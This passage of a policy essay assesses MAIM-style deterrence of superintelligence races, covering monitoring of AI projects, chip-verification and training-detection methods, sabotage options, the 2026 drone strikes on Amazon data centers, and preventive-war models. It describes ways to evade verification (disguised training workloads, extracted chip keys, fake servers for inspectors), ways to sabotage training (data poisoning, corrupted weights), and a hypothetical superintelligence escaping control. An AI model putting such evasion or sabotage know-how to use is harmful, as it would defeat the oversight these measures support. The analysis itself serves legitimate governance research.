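
### What shows from outside

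Governments can see the physical side of AI development fairly well. Large data centers need a lot of land, electricity and cooling, and a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so satellites and trade records give a rough idea of how much compute a rival has. Spies can learn more. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on projects at most AI companies.

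Satellites are less useful if a government wants to hide its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellite images would easily expose undeclared ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect the search to be difficult, partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. A single complex in the desert would be easy to spot, but a state might hide a large project in dozens of ordinary-looking buildings with about 5,000 chips each. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips instead.

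Satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. Arnold points out that AI also advances through better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on their leading models. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them. The world learned about R1 because DeepSeek published it, which a secret government project would not do.

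Arnold sees other difficulties. Progress may come in bursts, faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Spies would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories develop leading models, often at more than one site. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because the target cannot tell whether a spy wants to check its progress or steal its methods. And a government may spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

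Under MAIM, China could probably detect an American breakthrough more easily than the United States could detect a Chinese one. Arnold notes that American laboratories have lax security, while Chinese companies have close ties to their government and are harder to infiltrate. American analysts can study the many models that Chinese companies publish, but they learn nothing from these about models that stay private.

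### False alarms and missed breakthroughs

Arnold describes two mistakes American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was really preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had superintelligence.

Most alarms could be false even if intelligence agencies caught most dangerous projects. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 percent chance a rival is running a dangerous project this year. Agencies catch such a project 80 percent of the time, but they also raise the alarm over a harmless one 10 percent of the time. The chance of a real alarm is then 0.05 × 0.8, or 4 percent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1, or 9.5 percent, so about seven alarms in ten are false. If the agencies demanded stronger evidence, they would raise fewer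 false alarms but miss more real projects.

False alarms and missed projects both weaken deterrence. If every alarm leads to sabotage, a state that holds back still has a 10 percent chance of losing its data centers, while a state that races has an 80 percent chance. The threat deters states because of that difference. More false alarms or missed projects would shrink it, until a state had little reason to hold back. An attack based on mistaken intelligence could also start a war.

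Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not states adopt MAIM. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a rival that expects its project to go unnoticed has little reason to fear sabotage.

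### What METR learned from inside Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of how much outsiders can learn. In August, Anthropic published a report claiming that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this claim for METR against the report's internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

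Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But the internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They relied entirely on what Anthropic had written down, and the company could veto their review, though it removed nothing.

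The speed of Anthropic's research matters more for a red line. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher.

METR had much better access for its later study of that question, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with the researchers, but its staff still disagreed. Most settled on about twice the earlier pace, though Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

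A foreign intelligence agency that stole all of Anthropic's files would have the same trouble without researchers to explain them, so some of Arnold's problem would remain even if nobody kept secrets.

### Recursion as a red line

Recursion, the main red line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, covers only fully autonomous AI research. In a post on X, Hendrycks said that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

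David Abecassis of MIRI sets three conditions for a red line. A rival must be unable to reach the dangerous result without crossing it, other states must be able to monitor it, and they must be able to communicate it clearly. He thinks recursion does badly on all three.

Abecassis warns of "salami slicing", in which a rival takes many small steps, none of which seems to justify a response. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose AI does 90 percent of a laboratory's research a hundred times faster than before, and people do the other 10 percent at the old pace. The whole program speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100), or about nine times. That is close to the tenfold speedup that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, but because people still do some of the work, a government could truthfully say that it had not crossed a line drawn at fully autonomous research.

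Recursion also seems unlikely to have a sharp start. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could keep rising without recursion beginning on any particular day. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also expected that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

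It has already proved hard to tell whether AI models have crossed a threshold in a company's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If evaluators with inside access could say only that a crossing was plausible, two hostile governments are unlikely to agree on whether one has happened.

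Abecassis adds that developers can approach automated AI research without aiming for it, because models that are better at programming are usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after its main training ends. A government that watched only the largest training runs could miss these later gains.

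Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of a vague red line that still deters is the American threat to respond to a severe cyberattack. That threat is vague about how severe an attack must be and what the United States would do, but everyone would know if the power grid went down. With recursion, states would also be unsure whether the forbidden act had taken place.

Their other example, laws that use words such as "reasonable", has a similar weakness. A court applies such words after hearing evidence from both sides, but a government considering sabotage would have to judge alone, on partial evidence, before the harm occurred.

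### Whether rivals would have time

Abecassis also argues that a recursion could happen too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take him to mean that it could take only days to weeks, and reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

The evidence suggests that recursive self-improvement would take months rather than days. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. Toby Ord's argument about how long each round of improvement takes also supports months. To finish in days, the process would have to get nearly all its gains from quick changes, such as rewriting the software around a model.

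Months might still be too little time. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR took 12 weeks to study the company and publish its assessment. The faster improvement METR measured had begun about a year earlier. If a recursion takes six months, and a rival needs three months to be confident that it is happening, one to decide and one to carry out sabotage, the rival has one month to spare. A government could save time by preparing its sabotage in advance, but preparation would not help it decide whether to go ahead.

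Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that states could agree on earlier red lines with wider safety margins. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the gathering of large amounts of compute in one place. Other states could monitor these activities much more easily, but the earlier lines would also restrict a lot of harmless AI. A limit on compute would also need regular tightening, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. States therefore have to trade off how easily they can monitor a line against how close it is to the danger.

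### What verification could add

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand verification, in which states let one another check what they are doing. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to a project that it can see only if the other side is open about it. Espionage partly solves this problem, since a state may sometimes learn enough to make its threat believable. But American laboratories are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, so espionage helps Beijing more than Washington.

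Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large AI projects:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters;
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

States could use the last three methods with little preparation, but the value of these methods depends on how many insiders stay loyal. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until researchers improve them substantially. Scher and Thiergart also found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, though physical inspections could begin at once.

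**Chip location** is the most advanced of the new technical methods. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must come from within 1,000 kilometers. Servers in several places can narrow the area further. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometers, usually enough to identify the country.

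*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates the cost at under $1 million over several years, with several dozen servers. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), researchers used public measurement servers to work out the region a rented cloud chip must be in, and could then reject false claims about its location.

The method fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another machine can then impersonate the chip. Legitimate replies also vary in speed, so the server has to allow extra time, and each extra millisecond lets a smuggler place the chip up to 100 kilometers farther away. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, propose building a 5G radio into the chip's package, so that nearby base stations can time the replies and the host computer's software cannot interfere.

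Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate methods that could be in use within about a year. They rate these methods for enforcing American export controls, which is easier than checking on a rival government.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
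| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, only for setup |
| Asking customers at short notice to return random chips | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Timing signals to locate chips | New | High | Not invasive |

**Inspectors** can see more than a timing signal reveals, but people can fool them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers stood in for equipment already sent to China, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. A government would have far greater resources than these men for deceiving inspectors. Avellar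 and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works, and they warn that AI could fake a video feed.

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to tell training from other work using nine readings that NVIDIA chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and devised 20 families of methods for disguising training. Their software was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent of the time on the hardest disguised workloads, where random guessing would be right half the time. It also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of harmless workloads. The results assume that the chip's owner cannot tamper with the readings, and preventing that would require new protections in the hardware.

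A power meter outside the chip is harder to tamper with but easier to mislead. Training draws power in a regular rhythm because the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for recognizing that rhythm, and five loads that were not training all scored as training. More detailed measurements may help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the electric current of an NVIDIA H200 chip, including during runs that hid training inside the ordinary work of answering users. But a decoy can carry out the steps of training and discard the result.

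These tests also detect something other than the proposed red line. A recursion would include training, but much of it would consist of finished models writing code, planning experiments and reading results, and the power readings from that work look like those from any other use of AI. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring running models is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because inspectors would have to know about every copy.

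The **AI inspectors** that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which would report only a verdict, might be able to recognize a recursion. NVIDIA's chips already have protected areas that could be limited to running code both sides had approved, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-funded state. Both governments would also have to agree on a definition of recursion precise enough for the inspector to apply. METR's staff looked at the same evidence and thought the pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. A verdict of compliance would hide such uncertainty from the government relying on it.

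MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off their chips if the available methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are not doing forbidden work. Inspectors or other approved methods would then have to keep confirming that the chips stay off. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can find out what it is computing, but the owner loses all the legitimate work the chip was doing.

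## Would the threat of sabotage stop a determined state?

Even if a government can see exactly what its rival is doing, its threat to sabotage a dangerous project works only if the rival would rather hold back than go ahead and risk sabotage. Several critics of MAIM think a determined rival would take the risk, because a state that tries and fails ends up little worse off than one that never tried.

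### What a failed attempt costs

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that halting AI development has "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that delay will not deter a state that hopes for world dominance or fears a rival's.

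A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let G be the state's net gain if nobody stops its project, and q the chance that rivals do stop it. C is what the state loses by trying and being stopped, compared with never trying. The state races if

(1 − q)G > qC,

so it holds back only if q is above G/(G + C). The table sets G at 100.

| What a failed attempt costs the state | C | Chance of being stopped that would deter it |
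|---|---|---|
| Nothing it would have kept by holding back | 0 | 100% |
| The project | 5 | Above 95% |
| The project and data centers that ran ordinary services | 25 | Above 80% |
| As much as the prize is worth | 100 | Above 50% |

In the RAND argument, C is close to zero. That seems too low, because under MAIM states have to give up only bids for dominance. A state that holds back keeps its chips, researchers and commercial AI, while a maimed state may lose some of these, and its lead as well. If its rival is six months behind, an eight-month setback puts it two months behind the rival. Even so, C is probably still well below G when the prize is power over the rest of the world.

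The chance of being stopped, q, is also lower than it first appears, because rivals have to notice the project in time, their leaders have to order the sabotage, and the sabotage has to work. If each step has a 90 percent chance, q is 0.9^3, or about 73 percent. For q to reach 95 percent, each step would need a chance of about 98 percent.

More than one rival may act, which strengthens the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a project is at risk if any rival finds it unacceptable. Two rivals, each with an independent 73 percent chance of stopping it, would together have about a 93 percent chance. In practice the combined chance would be lower, because a project hidden well enough to escape one rival would probably escape the other.

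A state would be much easier to deter if it feared losing control of its own AI. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its superintelligence would escape and it would lose 300, and an 80 percent chance that it would gain 100. Its expected gain, G, is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300, or 20, and with C at 5 the threshold for deterring it falls from 95 to 80 percent.

Ordinary caution helps less. Abecassis grants that governments are often averse to risk and may refuse a gamble that looks good on average. But if a leader counts every loss double, a C of 5 becomes 10, and the threshold falls only to 91 percent. He also thinks that fear or ambition could lead leaders to take risks they would normally refuse, and that governments may let private companies continue because intervening might make them lose the race.

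Rivals could raise C by threatening a state's assets other than the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say they could do this long before the state's data center opens. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such threats, which would turn it from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable, so MAIM would lose one of its main advantages over MAD.

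### Slowing a race instead of stopping it

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that pursues superintelligence no matter what. Other states would escalate their interference gradually, showing how strongly they objected and how much further they might go. Even if nobody attacked, the racing state would have to spend heavily on defenses, leaving less for research. If it fortified its project and refused all demands for openness, its rivals would have ample proof of its intentions.

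They also want to tie the threat to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, so that a racing state turns to safer ones. The formula supports this part of the reply. Suppose a recursion would bring a gain of 100, slower research directed by people would bring 40, and failure would bring a loss of 5 either way. Without sabotage, the state chooses recursion. Now suppose rivals would stop a recursion 70 percent of the time but slower research only 20 percent of the time. The recursion is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 5 = 26.5, and the slower research is worth 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 5 = 31. The state therefore switches to slower research, although a 70 percent chance of sabotage is far too low to stop it from racing altogether.

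For that to work, rivals must be able to tell a recursion from ordinary AI-assisted research, and the change from one to the other may be gradual. The reply also weakens the original claim, since MAIM was supposed to make a bid for dominance pointless and this version only makes it slower, more expensive and easier to recognize. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any real state would press on against the response they describe. But they identify the final stage of that response only as "sober next steps", without the detail a determined state would want.

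### Whether sabotage can disable a project

The quietest sabotage interferes with a model's training. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning the data, corrupting the model's internal numbers, or disrupting the software that handles faulty chips. Abecassis answers that developers measure a model's performance closely throughout training and can go back to the last good copy. Damage they notice after three weeks would set them back about that long.

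Hackers could also try to destroy the chips. Stuxnet, the usual precedent, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. An attack that destroyed 11 percent of a project's chips would stretch a 100-day training run to about 112 days. The damage could also be limited if the project used several kinds of chip in buildings owned by different companies, or if staff cut the power before it spread.

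Missiles would do more damage to each building, but the attacker would have to hit enough buildings. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild or move its training to other sites. The model is a set of files, so copies stored elsewhere would survive.

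Defenders of MAIM can answer that a state doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets if the most advanced work happens in a few places. Hendrycks and Khoja think it does, because that work needs enormous data centers. They add that rivals could also exploit weak security or block the supply of chips. Barnett and Scher suggest that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, if dangerous AI turns out to need them.

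The underlying disagreement is over how much of a country's compute a dangerous project needs and how widely the project can be spread out. If it needs the country's largest data center, one successful strike could stop it for a long time. But if the country's AI chips were spread evenly over 300 sites and the project needed only a fifth of them, rivals would have to destroy more than 240 sites. Training one enormous model favors big sites, although developers are learning to divide the work. A recursion would be easier to spread out, because much of the work would be done by copies of a finished model running in parallel. The activity that Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter may therefore be one of the hardest to stop by bombing.

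Cutting off the supply of chips would affect every site at once, but the project would keep the chips it already had. The cutoff would therefore do the most harm to a project that still had to grow.

Tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in a crisis, give a little evidence about how leaders would respond to sabotage. Abecassis describes two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept going, only more slowly, and he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. These games are weak evidence that real sabotage would fail, because their outcomes depend on what the organizers and players already believe about sabotage. The players' persistence is better evidence about whether leaders would want to continue.

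### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran attacked Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones on March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. The attack provides the first real evidence of what happens when a state bombs data centers.

Amazon divides its cloud business into regions, each with several separate sites called availability zones, so that if one fails the others can take over. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates on the same day. The drones damaged buildings and disrupted power. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that water used to fight the fires caused further damage at some sites.

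The damage lasted much longer than Amazon first suggested. The company at first expected repairs to take at least a day, then warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. On September 15, more than six months after the attack, Amazon said it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the zones in the Emirates. It was still trying to restore two other Emirati sites, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

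The March drones may not have caused all of the loss in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the data center there months later, and that Iranian state media claimed it had been "destroyed".

Most customers recovered anyway, by restoring backups or copying data to Amazon's other regions. Customers whose only copy was in Bahrain or in the lost Emirati zone did not get their data back. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that spreading data across zones offers limited protection when an attack damages several sites in one region.

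The strikes give some support to both sides of the argument about AI projects. A few drones put large commercial sites out of action for more than six months. The American lead over China is only a matter of months, so a project that lost its main site for that long could lose its lead. But customers with copies elsewhere kept operating, and an AI developer would be careless not to keep copies of its best model in several places.

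The developer would still need somewhere to run the model, and finding it is harder for a leading laboratory than for a bank. Justin Copie, the chief executive of a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce computing capacity is. In an emergency, a government could take chips from other users, but a private company would have to compete for them.

### Hardening and spreading out

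The Emirates had been planning one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States, with 5 gigawatts of capacity on a single site of about 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. In a video released in April, Iran's armed forces named the first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which had not been public.

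According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the campus will now probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials are also considering these protections:

- building some sites underground, and perhaps inside mountains for military data;
- interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles;
- blast-resistant concrete;
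- backup power and cooling.

The report relies on anonymous sources, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says that work is progressing as planned. If the sources are right, the attacks led the Emirates to spread out and fortify their AI project rather than cancel it. This does not test MAIM directly, because the Emirates want protection from a hostile neighbor and are not trying to build superintelligence. But an AI power could respond to sabotage in the same way, and the next attack would then be less likely to work.

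Sabotage that only delays a project has to be repeated. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. If a first attack has a 90 percent chance of success, and a second has a 60 percent chance because the target has since dispersed its chips, the chance that both succeed is 54 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that hardening is impractical, but their case is mostly against bunkers. They say that no current defense can protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one could bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and enlarging the site tenfold would be prohibitively difficult. Their estimate of the extra construction time implies that a data center that normally takes two years to build would take six to ten underground, which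 could be too late to help win the AI race.

Those are good reasons to doubt that a state would put a whole project underground. They apply much less to dividing the project among many ordinary buildings. This would slow the project, since its chips would have to exchange data over long distances, but the state could start at once with data centers it already had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI could help developers monitor their own projects so closely that covert sabotage becomes infeasible. But AI is also improving cyberattacks, and nobody knows yet whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

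Some American strategists want the United States to become harder to sabotage. Mazarr proposes hiding and dispersing parts of its AI infrastructure, defending it against physical and virtual attack, and adding spare capacity. He thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, not on a standing threat to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

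Mazarr's proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single moment when one state could dominate the others. If he is wrong, nobody outside a country full of well-protected data centers could stop a runaway recursion there.

MAIM has a related problem, because the threat lasts only if states agree to stay vulnerable or if protection stays too slow and expensive. No such agreement exists, and the Emirati plans suggest that a state under attack may be willing to pay for protection.

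### Whether a rival would go through with it

The Gulf strikes are a poor guide to how a state would treat the AI projects of a nuclear power. Iran was already at war and firing at neighbors that hosted American forces. Neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, so they were not trying to hold back anyone's AI. The targets were also close to Iran, whereas a Chinese strike on a data center in Texas would have to cross the Pacific.

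Ma (2026) reports in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* that David Deptula, a retired American general, sees the Iranian strikes as proof that data centers are an extension of national power. If governments come to agree, they will be quicker to attack data centers in wartime. They will also be more likely to treat a peacetime strike on their own data centers as an attack on the nation, which would make such a strike more dangerous to carry out and the threat of one harder to believe.

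Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. They point out that most people see training AI as normal business and bombing data centers as unacceptable, so the saboteur would look like the aggressor.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state seeking dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defense. They expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became accepted only after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and both superpowers had them. Sabotage has to come before anyone has built a superintelligence, so leaders would have to change their minds without having seen what one can do.

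Waiting for proof would also be risky. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking. A racing state therefore has reason to hurry through the period when it is vulnerable, and its rivals have reason to act on weaker evidence than they would like.

A state considering sabotage can make a calculation much like the racing state's. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would do it 100 units of harm, and it is 70 percent sure that the project will succeed if left alone. A cyberattack with a 50 percent chance of stopping the project would then prevent an expected 0.5 × 0.7 × 100, or 35, units of harm, so the government would order it if the expected harm from retaliation were lower than that. A missile strike with a 90 percent chance of stopping the project would prevent an expected 63 units. But if the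 strike carried even a 10 percent risk of a nuclear war that would do 1,000 units of harm, its expected harm would be at least 100, and the government would hold back.

With these numbers, the racing state can expect the cyberattack but not the missiles. A 50 percent chance of being stopped is far below the 95 percent that would deter it if it risked only its project. The most believable threats are the least able to end a project, which is probably MAIM's most serious weakness as a deterrent. This weakness also explains why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their arsenal of cyberattacks on AI projects. An attack that could reliably disable a project without killing anyone would be effective and believable, but Barnett and Scher warn that governments may be too slow to develop one.

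## How could sabotage lead to war?

Cyberattacks are the most believable threat against a rival's AI project, but a government that orders one cannot be sure the conflict will stop there. It may decide that only a larger attack will work, or its rival may mistake a small attack for the start of a big one. Either way, a government escalates because it fears what the other side will be able to do later.

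### Why a rising state cannot reassure its rival

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so two governments that could foresee its result should prefer to settle without fighting. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* examines why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that governments hide their strength and so misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its future power against a rival, but nothing makes it keep that promise once it has the power. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

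Suppose two equal states share an income of 1 each period, and each values every period at 0.9 times the one before. A steady income is then worth ten times its amount per period, so keeping half the total is worth 5. A war now would destroy much of the income and leave each state with 0.3 per period, worth 3. If the threatened state waits and its rival wins dominance next period, it gets 0.5 now and nothing afterward. If the chance of that is p, waiting is worth

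5(1 − p) + 0.5p = 5 − 4.5p,

which is less than 3 once p passes about 44 percent.

Both states would do better with a binding deal. Even if dominance were certain, the threatened state would accept 0.28 per period afterward, because 0.5 + 9 × 0.28 is slightly more than 3. The rising state would keep the other 0.72. But once dominant, it would have no reason to keep paying, and it cannot pay enough in advance. Giving its rival all of the current period's income would raise the threshold only from 44 to about 56 percent.

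The threshold depends heavily on how destructive the war would be.

| What war leaves each state per period | Chance of dominance above which war looks better |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.05 or less | Never |

A nuclear war between great powers belongs in the bottom row, so no government in this example would knowingly choose one. A government might still choose sabotage and accept some risk of nuclear war. Suppose sabotage has a 60 percent chance of ending the danger of dominance and otherwise changes nothing. The table shows the highest risk of war the threatened state would accept.

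| Chance of rival dominance | Value of waiting | Value of sabotage if no war follows | Highest risk accepted if war leaves 0.3 per period | Highest risk accepted if war leaves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.55 | 4.82 | 15% | 6% |
| 25% | 3.88 | 4.55 | 44% | 15% |
| 40% | 3.20 | 4.28 | 84% | 25% |

In the bottom row, a state that would never start a nuclear war accepts up to a one-in-four chance of causing one, because waiting has become such a bad option. The figures are calculated as if domination and nuclear war were equally bad. A leader who thinks nuclear war is worse would accept less risk.

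### What leaders would have to believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) studied three scenarios in which the race to AGI might tempt a state to attack. They found that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The finding is the same in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

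Their framework has four variables, as quoted by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect;
- how well different kinds of preventive action would work;
- what those actions would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, including a rival that makes excessive demands once it is stronger.

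In the two-state example, the expected shift determines the value of waiting, and what a state would lose by acting determines the value of war. Burdette and Demelash conclude that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect the change to be fast and the first mover's advantage to last.

How long the advantage lasts makes a large difference. If the rival were certain to win dominance but equal shares resumed after five periods, waiting would be worth about 3.2, compared with 3 for war. A government that expects to catch up eventually therefore has much less reason to fight, provided it expects to survive until then.

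The finding about monopolies matters for plans to build a national lead because the leader may have reason to attack, whereas supporters of these plans worry mainly about attacks on the leader. Suppose a state with a monopoly on AGI takes 0.8 of the income, and its rival will catch up next period and restore equal shares. Waiting is worth 0.8 now plus 5 from equal shares later, discounted by 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A successful attack that keeps the monopoly but costs 0.1 per period is worth 7, and a failed one that ends in war is worth 3. The leader therefore gains by attacking if its chance of success is above about 58 percent. An article in Lawfare describes the same temptation, but adds that the American and Russian nuclear arsenals should discourage a leader from attacking either country.

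Past behavior also suggests that such attacks are unlikely between nuclear powers. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but did not do it, even though China was far weaker. However, American leaders did not expect a Chinese bomb to give Beijing control of the world, while some people expect superintelligence to give a state that control.

Clark concludes from the RAND paper that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become seems plainly right, but that leaders who believe it are more likely to attack. This is a problem for MAIM, because the threat of sabotage deters only governments that take superintelligence seriously, and those governments also have the strongest motive for a preventive war.

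RAND has also run exercises in which participants advise the US government on how to respond to an AGI breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises cannot show how a president would act, but the same beliefs pushed participants in the direction Burdette and Demelash predict.

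Uncertainty about what AGI will do could raise or lower the risk of war. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of research on preventive action, says this uncertainty may make the pressure to act especially strong. It may also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that the advantages of getting AGI first are easy to overstate. Armies adapt to whatever their enemies do, so even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily. Governments that accepted this would have little reason to race in secret. In the two-state example, they would put p close to zero and wait.

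### The fear of being trampled

Foreign governments may fear American AI whether or not it could ever give the United States decisive power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" for the most extreme version of what these governments fear, which is that the United States would use its advantage to threaten another country's survival. They think a government that feared trampling might accept the risk of nuclear war to prevent it.

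An adversary would feel so threatened only if it believed that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that Washington would want to use it this way. If it were equally sure of all three, it would have to be about 76 percent sure of each for the combined probability to reach the 44 percent threshold. At 50 percent each, the combined probability is only 12.5 percent. Patell and Guest put Burdette and Demelash at the low end of estimates of preventive conflict, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

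Reassurance gets harder as an adversary becomes more convinced that the advantage is coming. Patell and Guest name two reasons, which restate Fearon's commitment problem for AI:

- **Power shift.** A promise may bind the United States today because breaking it would damage its reputation or alliances. Those costs could look trivial beside the gains from a decisive advantage, so an aggressive government could act restrained until it had one.
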